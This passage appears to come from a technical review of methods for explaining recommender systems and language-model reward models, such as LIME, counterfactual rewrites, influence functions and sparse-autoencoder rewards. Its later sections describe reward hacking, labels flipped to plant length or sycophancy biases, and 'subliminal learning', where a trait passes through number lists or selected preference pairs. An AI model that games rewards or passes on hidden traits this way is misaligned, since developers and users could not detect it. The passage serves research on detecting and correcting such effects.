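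The comparison isn't exact, because Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated accuracy with settings chosen after the experiment, while participants saw summaries made with the original settings. It still gives reason to doubt that a description of people's taste is accurate when they approve of it. Their approval of a description of a language model's preferences would be even weaker evidence of accuracy, since they have no inside knowledge of those preferences.

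Wojtowicz and colleagues also produced 15 dimensions for language-model responses, including conciseness, structure and depth, but didn't test these on people. The dimensions account for only 6.2% of the variance in the embeddings of the responses, compared with about 15% for dilemmas and films and 17% for wines. They also overlap with one another more than the dimensions for dilemmas, films and wines do.

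A short list of sensible reasons describes chatbot replies less completely than it describes films. This low coverage doesn't prove that the dimensions miss what people care about, because much of the variance may come from the topic of a response, which matters little when both responses answer the same prompt. But the list is also likely to miss influences that nobody would offer as a reason. An annotator who tends to pick the reply with more bold text will seldom say so, and a language model asked for good reasons to choose that reply may not mention it either.

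## Tests that change the item or the response

Counterfactual tests can distinguish between explanations that fit the same choices equally well. For example, someone who suspects that a reward model favours polite replies can remove the politeness from a reply and see whether its score falls.

It is hard to edit one feature without changing others. Deleting "I'd be happy to help with that" makes a reply less polite but also shorter, and the score may fall because of the length instead. Films are even harder to edit, because nobody can turn *The Matrix* into a Western without changing other things about it. Many methods for explaining recommendations therefore look for patterns in what the recommender already does, without changing anything.

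### Rules that copy a recommender's output

Zhang and Chen describe one such method, which Peake and Wang published in 2018 to explain recommenders that rely on unnamed factors. For each user, it combines the items given to the recommender with the items it recommended. It then searches these records for association rules, which are patterns in which people who have one item tend to have another.

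Suppose 400 users have watched *Alien*, and the recommender suggests *Blade Runner* to 300 of them. The rule from *Alien* to *Blade Runner* then has a confidence of 75%, and the recommender can tell those 300 users that it suggested *Blade Runner* because they watched *Alien*. Peake and Wang define fidelity as the percentage of recommended items that at least one of their rules can explain.

This measures coverage rather than faithfulness. If nearly everyone who has watched *Alien* has also watched *Star Wars*, and the recommender's score for *Blade Runner* depends only on *Star Wars*, the rule about *Alien* would still cover the same 300 recommendations and earn the same fidelity. The *Alien* and *Star Wars* explanations predict different results only for people who have seen one film and not the other, or when someone removes *Alien* from a user's history and reruns the recommender.

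Treating a good imitation as a faithful explanation assumes that models which make the same predictions reason in the same way, which is the first of Jacovi and Goldberg's assumptions. Shmaryahu, Shani and Shapira, in *Post-hoc Explanations for Complex Model Recommendations using Simple Methods*, accept that such rules don't reveal how the model chose an item, though they may still help the user. Their method runs six simple recommenders alongside a complex one. If a simple recommender also gives the item a high enough score, the site can show that recommender's reason. *The FacT* (2019) raises the same problem with explanations that cite the most similar users or items in a model's learned vectors, which aren't guaranteed to match how the model works.

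### A simple model fitted around one recommendation

Local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, or LIME, also imitate a complex model, but only near the case that needs explaining. The method has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of other cases and have the complex model score them.
2. Give each case a weight that shrinks with its distance from the one to be explained.
3. Fit a simple model to the scores, usually a weighted sum of readable features.
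4. Present the features with the largest weights as the explanation.

The simple model e is the one that minimises

sum of π(x′) × (f(x′) − e(z′))² + Ω(e), where π(x′) = e^(−D²/σ²)

Here f(x′) is the complex model's score for a sampled case, and e(z′) is the simple model's score for the same case, based on the case's readable features. In the formula for π, e is the usual mathematical constant and D is the distance. Ω penalises complicated explanations. If σ is 1, a case at distance 0.5 has a weight of 0.78 and one at distance 2 has a weight of 0.02, so distant cases barely count.

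LIME-RS adapts this to recommenders and explains film recommendations in terms of genres. It samples only real films, choosing popular ones more often, to avoid inventing films such as a Western version of *The Matrix*. But the sampled films may have little in common with the recommended one, and they differ from it in much more than genre.

Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues (2021), in *Adherence and Constancy in LIME-RS Explanations for Recommendation*, tested LIME-RS on two recommenders that use descriptions of films. Attribute item-kNN finds films with similar attributes and also uses people's ratings. The vector space model describes users and films by the same attributes and recommends the closest matches. The researchers ran LIME-RS ten times on each user's top recommendation, with a new random sample each time.

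They measured constancy, which is how often the most common genre in a given position appeared there across the ten runs, and adherence, which is whether the film belongs to the genres named. The datasets were MovieLens 1M (6,040 users), MovieLens Small (610 users) and Yahoo! Movies (7,636 users).

| Dataset | Recommender | Constancy of first genre | Constancy of fifth genre | First genre wrong for the film | First three all wrong |
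|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | Attribute item-kNN | 91% | 57% | 28% | 5% |
| MovieLens 1M | Vector space | 89% | 78% | 54% | 11% |
| MovieLens Small | Attribute item-kNN | 88% | 56% | 24% | 2% |
| MovieLens Small | Vector space | 95% | 80% | 44% | 4% |
| Yahoo! Movies | Attribute item-kNN | 92% | 58% | 36% | 5% |
| Yahoo! Movies | Vector space | 97% | 91% | 10% | 0.2% |

For the vector space model on MovieLens 1M, LIME-RS usually gave the same first genre each time it was run, yet in more than half of the explanations the film didn't belong to that genre. Getting the same answer from repeated runs is therefore little reassurance. A genre that the film lacks can hardly be why the system recommended it, so adherence, which means naming a genre the film belongs to, is a minimum requirement. Adherence doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, because a film may belong to a genre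 that played no part in its score.

The results also depend heavily on the recommender. LIME-RS made more errors with the vector space model than with the other recommender on MovieLens, but far fewer on Yahoo! Movies. Anelli and colleagues suggest that LIME-RS can find little when a recommender hardly distinguishes one user's taste from another's, and that the genre data may contain too little information. Both recommenders were weak. On MovieLens 1M, they scored 0.023 and 0.017 on nDCG, a measure of ranking quality on which 1 is perfect, while recommending the most popular films scored 0.085.

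Accuracy can't fully explain how good the explanations were, though. The best ones were for the vector space model on Yahoo! Movies, which scored only 0.013. The study tested just two recommenders, neither of them matrix factorization, so it can't show which property matters most. It does show that an explainer's success with one model is weak evidence that it will work with another, and the researchers advise against applying LIME-RS directly to recommenders.

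### Weights for the words in a response

With text, LIME can change the response itself. It deletes random words, has the model score what is left, and estimates how much each word contributed to the score. SHAP is a related method that uses Shapley values from game theory. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the score when the word is added to different sets of the other words.

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, applied SHAP and LIME to reward modelling on HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset. In one pair, a user says they feel better when they get drunk. The preferred reply suggests deep breaths or mindfulness, while in the rejected reply the assistant says it is glad the user enjoys drinking. In the preferred reply, SHAP gives "alcohol" the largest contribution, +0.72, followed by "mindfulness" at +0.29. LIME ranks "calm" first and "alcohol"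 second. In the rejected reply, "alcohol" contributes only +0.14.

Oprea and Bâra conclude that the model responds to how a reply frames a word rather than to the word alone. The different contributions of "alcohol" support this, but a list of weights can't show which part of the framing mattered.

The second pair is harder to explain. Both replies suggest nasty pranks, tricking a gullible person out of a wallet or phone in the preferred reply and filling a locker with dog poop in the rejected one. LIME gives all the listed words negative weights, the largest being −0.0035 for "gullible" in the preferred reply and −0.0029 for "poop" in the rejected one. The listed weights add up to roughly −0.012 for each reply, so they don't show why one beat the other. Oprea and Bâra suggest that the model penalises explicit, degrading harm more than implicit harm, which is plausible but not established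 by the weights.

The warning from LIME-RS only partly applies here. LIME can only highlight words that are in the response, so it can't make an error like naming the wrong genre. But it still relies on random samples, so the order of two weights as close as −0.0035 and −0.0029 could easily reverse in another run. Ten runs with different samples, as in the LIME-RS study, would show whether it does.

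The explanation also depends on the model, as it did for recommenders. Even the improved versions of the ten models that Oprea and Bâra compared ranked between 68% and 83% of pairs correctly, so the reasons behind one model's scores may not explain another model's scores or the annotators' choices. Deleting words at random leaves broken sentences, and a reward model is least reliable on text unlike its training data. LIME-RS avoided that problem by sampling real films.

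The improved versions add four measurements to the text: length, toxicity, whether the reply refuses, and its similarity to the prompt. Together they raised the best model's AUC from 0.74 to 0.84. Toxicity helped most on its own, raising the AUC to 0.80. If anything, this large gain suggests that the original model had been missing some information about toxicity, so it isn't evidence that the model relied on toxicity.

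### Rewriting one quality at a time

A language model can change one quality of a response while keeping the text readable. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) uses such rewrites to explain why a reward model prefers one response to another. It lists 15 qualities, such as helpfulness, harmlessness, correctness and verbosity. For each quality, GPT-4o picks out the relevant words, then rewrites the preferred response to be worse in that respect, or the rejected one to be better.

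The reward model then scores the new versions. A rewrite that flips the preference is a counterfactual, and one that leaves it unchanged is a semifactual. In an example about exam advice, the reward model still favored the preferred reply after GPT-4o made it vague, but switched to the other reply after GPT-4o made the preferred one encourage cheating.

The method doesn't always find an edit that flips the preference. It found at least one for each of the two responses in 80% of comparisons on a dataset about helpfulness, 69% on one about harmlessness and 33% on a third with much longer responses. Methods that made untargeted edits did so in at most 26%. When no edit flips the preference, a user learns only which changes weren't enough to flip it.

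One result suggests that the method detects real differences between reward models. Only one of the three models tested had been trained on harmlessness data. When GPT-4o made the preferred responses in that dataset worse, this model was the most sensitive to harmful content. Its ranking of the 15 qualities correlated only weakly with the other two models' rankings (0.16 and 0.10), which correlated much more strongly with each other (0.68).

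Reward models can also make the same choice for different reasons. In one comparison, two models preferred a reply that withheld private information about a phone number to one that tried to find the number's owner. The model without harmlessness training switched its choice when GPT-4o made the preferred reply less appropriate, relevant, assertive, informative or sensitive. The other switched only when the reply became less sensitive or informative. Jiang and colleagues consider the second model's preference more trustworthy. This is one example, selected because it matched each model's overall pattern, but the original choices alone couldn't have revealed the difference.

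They also found undesirable preferences. The model with harmlessness training scored a reply about betting on dog fights higher when GPT-4o made it disrespectful or added false information. Two larger reward models, each with 8 billion parameters, also preferred disrespectful versions.

Counting flips can mislead, because whether a preference flips depends on how close the two scores were. A rewrite that lowers the preferred reply's score by 2 points will reverse a lead of 1 point but not a lead of 3, so a quality can seem more important merely because researchers tested it on close comparisons. Measuring the change in score avoids this, but it still doesn't show which quality caused the change, because a rewrite that makes a reply vaguer often makes it shorter too.

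### Rewriting twice

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) propose a way to cancel out some of these side effects. They noticed that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos when it rewrites a response, whatever the instruction. Suppose a reward model ignores whether a response has a positive or negative tone, but gives an extra point for text without typos.

| Version | Tone | Typos | Score |
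|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Negative | Yes | 3 |
| First rewrite | Positive | No | 4 |
| Second rewrite, back to the original tone | Negative | No | 4 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that a positive tone is worth 1 point. Comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer, 0, because both have lost their typos. For an attribute such as a positive tone, the method estimates

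effect = average of (score of the rewrite with the attribute − score of the rewrite without it)

where each pair consists of a rewrite and a rewrite of that rewrite. The problem isn't just theoretical. When Reber and colleagues reversed the tone of responses from HH-RLHF and then changed it back, one reward model's scores didn't return to their original distribution. In their experiments, estimates from a single rewrite were badly distorted by accidental correlations, and the double rewrite corrected this.

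The method measures an average effect over many responses, so it describes a general tendency rather than the reason for one score. The effect can also differ by direction, since making helpful replies unhelpful may lower scores more than making unhelpful replies helpful raises them.

Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average under two assumptions. One is that the side effects of a rewrite don't depend on its direction. Typo corrections meet this condition, but changes in length often won't. If GPT-4o lengthens replies when making them more helpful and shortens them when making them less helpful, the two rewrites still differ in length. The estimated effect of helpfulness may then include an effect of length.

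The other assumption is that the side effects and the attribute contribute to the score separately. If typos lower a positive reply's score more than a negative one's, the estimate holds only for the tidier text the rewriter produces.

There is also no single correct way to edit a response for a quality like helpfulness. Reber and colleagues point out that asking for a "more helpful" reply differs from asking for one made more helpful by adding relevant information. In the second case, some of the extra length could count as part of helpfulness. The explanation needs to include the instruction's wording, because the wording determines what "helpfulness" meant in the test.

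### Training an explainer on the results of tests

Both methods require someone to choose the qualities in advance. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to propose its own reasons for a reward model's preferences, using counterfactual tests to decide which reasons were good. Training has four stages:

1. GPT-4o sees pairs of responses, along with which one the reward model scored higher, and writes short reasons such as "answers the question before giving context". A smaller model learns to imitate these reasons from 4,825 examples.
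2. The smaller model suggests several reasons for each of 4,000 further pairs.
3. Another language model adds the behaviour in each reason to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A reason passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it.
4. Direct preference optimization trains the explainer to prefer the reasons that passed to those that didn't.

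The preference labels here come from how the reward model's score changes after edits, not from readers, so a reason that passes the test is preferred to one that fails, even if it is duller.

He and colleagues tested the explainer on 300 new pairs for each of three reward models, with three reasons per pair. These results are for the version that passed the two-way test most often. "Preference prediction" is how often another language model, given only the reason and the two responses, picked the one the reward model had scored higher.

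| Reward model | GPT-4o's reasons pass | Explainer before stage 4 | Explainer after stage 4 | Preference prediction, GPT-4o | Preference prediction, final explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 35.6% | 32.3% | 48.4% | 74.6% | 91.6% |
| Skywork | 35.0% | 27.1% | 41.4% | 79.2% | 86.2% |
| RM-Mistral | 38.1% | 35.9% | 45.3% | 76.9% | 87.5% |

Reasons learned by imitating GPT-4o passed slightly less often than GPT-4o's own, so the improvement came from the test results. Specific reasons also passed more often than broad ones. When GPT-4o had to choose from the 15 qualities that Jiang and colleagues listed, only 19% to 23% of its choices passed.

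Even so, more than half of the best explainer's reasons failed, and so did nearly two thirds of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o had read both responses and knew which one won, so its reasons were probably plausible. The final explainer's reasons for FsfairX identified the winning response 91.6% of the time but passed the two-way test only 48.4% of the time. Many of them correctly described how the winner differed from the loser, but the edits gave no evidence that the difference affected the score. The WIMHF features in the previous section have the same limitation.

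A failed test doesn't prove that a reason is false. The reward model may ignore the behaviour, or reward it in only one of the two responses. The rewriting model may also have made a poor edit or no edit. This last possibility is a concern because an edit with random effects should move the score in the predicted direction about half the time, but GPT-4o's reasons passed each one-way test less often than that.

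A pass doesn't prove much on its own either. Any change in the right direction counts, however small, and if effects were random, about a quarter of reasons would pass both tests. In an example from He and colleagues, two replies to a confused question about waves scored 4.6 and −4.2. The proposed reason was that the better reply invited the user to say which type of wave they meant. Removing the invitation lowered the score by only 0.3, so the invitation explains very little of the 8.8-point gap.

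Adding a similar question to the worse reply raised its score by 2.5, but the new question replaced an odd one about whether there are water waves on the moon, and removing that one may have helped just as much. Two language models rated these edits above 9 out of 10 on average for changing only what they should, but one of the two had also written the edits.

Testing in both directions offers some protection. If the rewriter always corrects typos, raising the lower score becomes easier but reducing the higher one becomes harder. Like the double rewrite, though, the test can't detect a side effect that reverses along with the edit. For example, adding detail usually makes a response longer and removing it makes the response shorter, so a reason that mentions added detail could pass both ways because of length.

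The explainer can also summarise what a reward model tends to favour. Given 100 pairs that RM-Mistral had scored, it listed 15 general tendencies. One is to favour plain answers without digressions, and another is to favour answers that go beyond the question to give background and wider implications. Both may be right for different prompts, but neither would help much to predict the score of a new reply unless we knew when it applied.

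### Using the reasons to correct a reward model

He and colleagues also used the explainer to look for reward hacking, which means gaining a higher reward without giving a better answer. They kept reasons that passed the two-way test on pairs where the reward model disagreed with human judges. For RM-Mistral, this gave six suspect behaviours:

- padding an answer with repetition;
- using more formal or prestigious language;
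- repeating the user's own details back to them;
- adding topics that the user didn't ask about;
- sounding more decisive than the evidence allows;
- attaching precise-looking uncertainty figures.

GPT-4o then added one of these behaviours to responses that people had rejected. The researchers trained the reward model further on the resulting pairs, mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones, to teach it to prefer the better answer despite the added behaviour. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same total number of ordinary pairs. The first two benchmarks below measure resistance to reward hacking and bias, and JudgeBench measures general ability. Each cell gives the scores of the original model, the copy trained on ordinary pairs and the copy trained on the mixture.

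| Reward model | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 / 74.8 / 77.8 | 62.6 / 65.1 / 70.4 | 58.6 / 59.4 / 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral | 70.2 / 76.2 / 78.7 | 69.0 / 70.1 / 74.5 | 63.5 / 61.6 / 62.2 |
| Skywork | 76.9 / 77.6 / 78.0 | 75.8 / 76.4 / 76.6 | 70.7 / 71.5 / 70.3 |

Extra training on ordinary pairs accounts for at least 60% of each gain on RewardHackBench. The targeted pairs contributed more on JudgeBiasBench, where they produced most of the improvement in FsfairX and RM-Mistral. Skywork, which started with the highest scores, hardly changed.

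These results suggest that the explainer found weaknesses worth correcting. But a list that a researcher wrote from memory might have worked as well, because padding and overconfident wording are familiar biases. Comparing that list with the explainer's would test more directly what the explanations add.

### Building the features into the score

A reward model can also calculate its score from features that people can inspect. This is what Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, set out to do with a design called SARM. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the internal activity of a language model halfway through its layers, then removed the later layers and calculated the reward directly from the autoencoder's features:

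reward = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + …

Each z is the strength of a feature in the response, and each w is a weight learned from preference pairs. In the version built from an 8-billion-parameter language model, only 192 of 65,536 features can contribute to any one score.

The Explicit Factor Model uses product features chosen before training, whereas in SARM, GPT-4o names the features afterwards by reading text that activates them. It labeled one feature with a positive weight "calculations and programming" and one with a negative weight "harmful actions and advice".

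This design didn't reduce accuracy. The largest SARM model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, compared with 71.8 for a conventional reward model with more parameters. Starting with a random autoencoder instead of the trained one lowered the score to 68.4, so the features contribute to the model's performance.

Zhang and colleagues also changed the weight of a feature that they had linked to safety using a different dataset. Scores rose for good responses to safety prompts and stayed almost the same for all other responses. Changing a weight can only affect responses in which its feature is active, so the effect was bound to be somewhat selective. The test was still useful because it showed that this feature was active mainly in good responses to safety prompts, as its description implied.

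The contributions SARM lists are faithful because they add up to the actual score, but nothing guarantees that the feature labels are accurate. GPT-4o labeled one feature "ethical considerations" because the feature responds to text about privacy, respect and responsible communication. The examples that activate it include advice never to ask for sensitive information by email, but also a stock closing line inviting the user to ask further questions. A reply that appears to be rewarded for ethical considerations may therefore be rewarded for a polite ending. Deleting the closing line and scoring the reply again would show how much of the reward came from that line.

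## Tests that change the training data

Editing a response can show what a trained model rewards, but not where that tendency came from. To find out, researchers change the training data and retrain the model, or estimate the effect of doing so.

### Removing one rated book

*Explaining Recommendations* (Bilgic and Mooney, 2005) described a simple test of this kind for LIBRA, a book recommender that combined the words describing each book with the ratings of similar readers. To measure how much a rated book influenced a recommendation, Bilgic and Mooney would ideally remove it from the reader's ratings, retrain the system, rescore the recommended book and subtract the new score from the old one. They rescaled the differences to run from −100 to 100 and showed readers which of the books they had rated influenced the recommendation most.

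Suppose LIBRA recommends a detective novel with a score of 6, and the largest influence becomes 100.

| Rated book removed | New score | Influence | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detective novel the reader loved | 4.5 | 1.5 | 100 |
| A history of London the reader liked | 5.7 | 0.3 | 20 |
| A thriller the reader disliked | 6.6 | −0.6 | −40 |

With this scaling, the top book always gets 100, even if removing it hardly changes the score. Readers can compare the influence of their books but can't tell whether any of them mattered much.

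Retraining LIBRA for every rated book took too long for a live web page, so Bilgic and Mooney approximated each book's influence. They trained the word-based classifier with and without the book, separately calculated the reader's correlations with other readers both ways, and averaged the two effects. A later section describes their test of whether these tables help readers judge books.

Removing one book at a time can miss a cause. If a reader loved two very similar detective novels, either might be enough to produce the recommendation, so each would seem to have almost no influence.

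### The smallest set of past actions

Other methods look for a set of actions to remove together. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which the system recommended *John Wick* to a user because they had liked *Taken* and *The Equalizer*. Without those likes, it would have recommended *Mean Girls*.

*PRINCE* (Ghazimatin, Balalau and colleagues, 2019) showed how to find the smallest such set for one kind of recommender. This recommender represents users, items, reviews and categories as points in a network and simulates a random walk that starts at the user and keeps jumping back there. Its top recommendation is the item with the highest long-run chance of being visited, excluding items the user already has.

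For each of the user's actions, such as a purchase or a rating, PRINCE calculates how much it adds to the recommended item's lead over a rival. In one small example, the recommended item scores 0.160 and the rival 0.085. The user's two actions contribute 0.095 and −0.022. Removing the first leaves a negative total, so the rival should win. Recalculating the scores without that action confirms this, as the recommended item falls to 0.078 and the rival rises to 0.110.

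Walks that return to the user multiply both items' scores by the same factor, so that factor can't affect which item wins. Each action's contribution therefore stays the same whichever other actions PRINCE removes. PRINCE can sort the actions by contribution, remove the largest first and stop when the rival wins. A user with 20 actions has more than a million possible sets of actions to remove, but PRINCE sorts only once per rival.

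Ghazimatin and colleagues prove that their method finds a smallest set of the user's actions whose removal would replace the recommendation with one of the other items considered. Removing a different set of the same size might also work, and other people's actions may have been just as necessary for the recommendation.

The size of the set also depends on which items can replace the recommendation. On Amazon data, the set averaged 5.09 actions when the replacement had to come from the original top three recommendations, but 1.80 when it could come from the top twenty. The user's history and the recommender were the same in both cases. An explanation such as "Because you liked X" therefore also needs to name what the user would have seen instead.

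Ignoring the rival item can produce a poor explanation. In one example, PRINCE attributed the recommendation of a baby stroller to a single high rating for a nursery storage unit. Without that rating, the user would have seen a Google Chromecast instead. A simpler method, which removed actions in order of their contribution to the stroller's score alone, had to remove five, starting with a rating for men's hair paste, before the recommendation changed.

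### Estimating the effect of retraining

PRINCE can recalculate its scores directly from the network. Most modern recommenders have learned parameters, so removing a rating properly means training again. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result without doing so:

change in parameters after removing an example ≈ (1/n) × H⁻¹ × gradient of that example's loss

Here n is the number of training examples. The gradient describes how the example's loss changes with the parameters, and the Hessian matrix H describes how sharply the average loss curves around the trained parameters.

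A film's average rating can be treated as a model with one parameter. If four people rate the film 5, 4, 4 and 1, the average is 3.5. If the loss is half the squared error, H is 1 and the gradient for the lowest rating is 3.5 − 1 = 2.5. The formula predicts that removing this rating will raise the average by 2.5 / 4 = 0.625, to 4.125. The true new average is 4.33. The estimate is too low because the formula assumes a small change, and one rating in four is a large part of the data.

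*Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Recommenders* (Tran, Ghazimatin and Saha Roy, 2021) uses such estimates in a method called ACCENT. The method adds up the estimated effects of removing a user's ratings on the score gap between the recommended film and a rival, and stops when the total should be enough to close the gap. For example, it attributed a recommendation of *The Silence of the Lambs* to the user's ratings of *Contact* and *Fargo*, and predicted that *Donnie Brasco* would be recommended without them.

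They then checked the estimates by removing each explanation's ratings and retraining the recommender. Across 452 users, when the replacement could come from the original top five, the predicted replacement ranked first 57% of the time with one neural recommender and 82% with another. In the second recommender, removing ratings chosen by attention weights put the predicted replacement first 73% to 77% of the time. Attention weights can therefore identify ratings that matter, but the estimates were more accurate and needed fewer ratings.

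The weaker result came with large estimation errors. The typical error was 0.36, while the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.34, so guessing the average effect every time would have been about as accurate. The estimates still correlated with the true effects (0.77), which suggests that they were better at ranking ratings by effect than at predicting when the recommendation would change. Tran and colleagues blame the assumption that removing a rating affects only the vectors of that user and item. They suggest retraining after each search and removing more ratings if the explanation fails.

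Even retraining can mislead, since Gabbolini and colleagues found that a new random start can change recommendations on its own. A test is less likely to succeed by chance if it requires a particular film to take first place. *On the Relationship Between Counterfactual Explainer and Recommender* (2022) reports that ACCENT's search can produce smaller explanations with potentially higher error rates. A short explanation is easier to read, but it may list slightly too few items for their removal to change the recommendation.

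*From Top-1 to Top-K* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compared PRINCE, ACCENT and a third method, LXR, on matrix factorization. LXR trains a separate model to pick the important items in a user's history. The table shows how often removing the chosen items pushed a recommendation out of the top three, with the average number removed in brackets.

| Method | Amazon | MovieLens 1M | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|
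| PRINCE | 21% (0.4) | 14% (10.3) | 17% (4.0) |
| ACCENT | 26% (0.5) | 18% (1.0) | 27% (0.9) |
| LXR | 74% (1.8) | 81% (11.2) | 71% (2.5) |

Averages below one mean that the method sometimes removed nothing. LXR succeeded far more often, though it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest set. PRINCE's proof doesn't cover matrix factorization, and its results here show that the guarantee helps little outside the recommender it was designed for.

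These rates aren't comparable with those from Tran and colleagues, because dropping out of the top three is a different result from losing first place to a named film. Nguyen and colleagues also kept the model's parameters fixed, so they tested what the trained recommender does with a shorter history, not what it would have learned without those items.

### Tracing a reward model's preferences to its data

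Testing 15,000 preference pairs one at a time would take 15,000 training runs. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, instead estimated how each pair affected a reward model's loss on a separate validation set:

influence = −(gradient of validation loss) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the pair's loss)

A positive value means that giving the pair more weight would make the reward model do worse on the validation set. Their reward model had 42 million trainable parameters, so H would have had nearly two quadrillion entries. They replaced the inverse of H with an approximation that needs only products of gradients, and compressed each gradient from 42 million numbers to about 65,000.

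To test the method, the researchers introduced a length bias by flipping 6.56% of the labels in data from HH-RLHF to favour the longer response. They then measured influence on a validation set in which the preferred responses were short and helpful. The influence scores identified the flipped labels with an AUC of 0.80. For labels flipped to favour sycophancy, meaning flattery or excessive agreement with the user, the AUC was 0.71. Other methods that scored each pair had an AUC of about 0.6.

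Min and colleagues also looked for errors in the original labels. People judged 47 of the 100 labels with the most harmful influence scores to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. Influence scores are therefore useful for deciding which labels to check, though people judged 38 of the flagged labels to be correct and 15 to be ties.

The results depend heavily on the validation set. When Min and colleagues used one from a different dataset, the AUC for length bias fell to 0.62. To find which pairs taught a model to favour long replies, a researcher must first supply good examples of the opposite preference, so the method is better at tracing a suspected preference than at discovering an unexpected one.

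Finding planted labels doesn't show that the scores accurately predict the effects of retraining. Min and colleagues say that comparing their estimates with exact influence is computationally infeasible for large language models. When they flipped the labels with harmful scores and retrained, accuracy on the validation sets improved significantly. They had used the same sets to calculate the scores, so the improvement may be smaller on other data.

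*Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025) used a smaller model and about 8,500 pairs of summaries, and tested the retrained reward models on separate data. Removing the 10% of pairs scored as most harmful raised accuracy by at most 1.5%, which wasn't statistically significant.

They also compared influence functions with gradient similarity, a simpler method that leaves out H. Removing the 30% of pairs that influence functions rated most helpful lowered accuracy to about 56%, while removing gradient similarity's top 30% lowered it to chance, so the simpler method had found pairs that mattered more. The two methods largely agreed about the worst pairs, but their lists of the best ones overlapped little more than random lists would. An explanation that cites the pairs that helped the model most could therefore cite quite different pairs depending on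 the method.

### How well the estimates predict retraining

Researchers often test influence functions on groups of examples. For example, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) measures how well influence scores rank the losses that result from training on 100 different halves of a dataset.

Predictions about a single example are much harder to check. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) removed individual examples from the training data of a small network. The correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to zero, because random differences between training runs were much larger than the effect of the removal. The predictions matched once the researchers averaged over many runs. The estimates were therefore informative, but a single retraining couldn't have confirmed or refuted them.

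The meaning of the scores is also uncertain for neural networks. The usual derivation assumes that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss, where one set of parameters is best. Neural networks rarely meet this condition. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) therefore interprets influence as how the trained model responds when an example gets more weight, not as a direct prediction of what retraining without the example would do.

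Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran a more controlled test on small language models. They removed every training sentence containing a particular grammatical construction or fact, then retrained the model to confirm that it no longer handled that construction or fact correctly. They then checked whether influence functions for the original model identified the removed sentences as influential.

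The highest-scoring sentences were relevant on average but didn't always contain the construction or fact. A sentence may score highly because it shares some other feature with the test case. This is the same difficulty as separating length from detail in preference pairs, and looking at individual training examples doesn't remove it. The study concerns grammar and facts, so its error rates may not apply to preference data.

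### Reversing a thousand labels

Movva and colleagues used their list of readable features to choose which labels to change. When LMArena users voted against a refusal, they often favoured a response that met a harmful request. A reward model trained on their votes picked the right answer on only 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%.

The researchers found the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, reversed up to 1,000 of the labels and retrained the reward model. Its safety accuracy rose by 37 percentage points to 46.2%. Accuracy on the other parts of the benchmark, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

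This experiment shows that changing labels selected by a readable description can change what a reward model prefers, which a correlation between a feature and people's votes cannot establish. It also avoids the approximations in influence functions, because Movva and colleagues retrained the model.

But reversing a label both removes a vote against refusing and adds one in favour, so some of the improvement may come from the new votes. Deleting the same 1,000 pairs would better show how much the original votes contributed. The corrected reward model still failed most of the safety questions, and the experiment didn't test a chatbot trained with it.

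### Preferences that leave no readable trace

Movva and colleagues could find the pairs responsible because a refusal is easy to recognise. Cloud and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a model can also pick up a preference from data that seems to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
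2. Discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Train a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student sometimes becomes much more likely to choose cats. The lists carry a statistical trace of the teacher's preference, though a person reading them would see only numbers. Nief and colleagues cite earlier work that found this trace at the points where the teacher and student would predict different digits. Leaving those digits out of training removed the effect.

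But the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues reproduced it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small correction to the model and leaves its original parameters unchanged. The effect depended on the size of the correction, and it disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. One model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and 50.4% afterwards, but in only 12.9% when the researchers removed the system prompt used in training.

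These results make it unlikely that every hidden pattern in a dataset will change a model's preferences. The problem is still relevant to preference tuning, since both studies of influence on reward models described above also used LoRA.

Ordinary preference data can carry hidden preferences too. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a way to select existing pairs that will pass on a trait such as sycophancy. A teacher model first calculates how much more probable it finds the chosen response than the rejected one. It repeats the calculation with an instruction to show the trait, and the pair's score is the difference:

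score = log-probability gap with the instruction − log-probability gap without it

The researchers selected 25,000 of 740,000 pairs to pass on either sycophancy or misalignment (harmful behaviour that developers don't want). Training on those pairs with direct preference optimization increased the intended trait more than training on randomly selected pairs. The original experiments worked best when teacher and student shared an architecture, but these effects also appeared in different models.

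The judge can also be the source of the preference. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student model writes lists of numbers or invented words, and a judge with a favourite animal scores them. The student picks up this preference through the scores. A developer could inspect every response and still not see why some scored higher.

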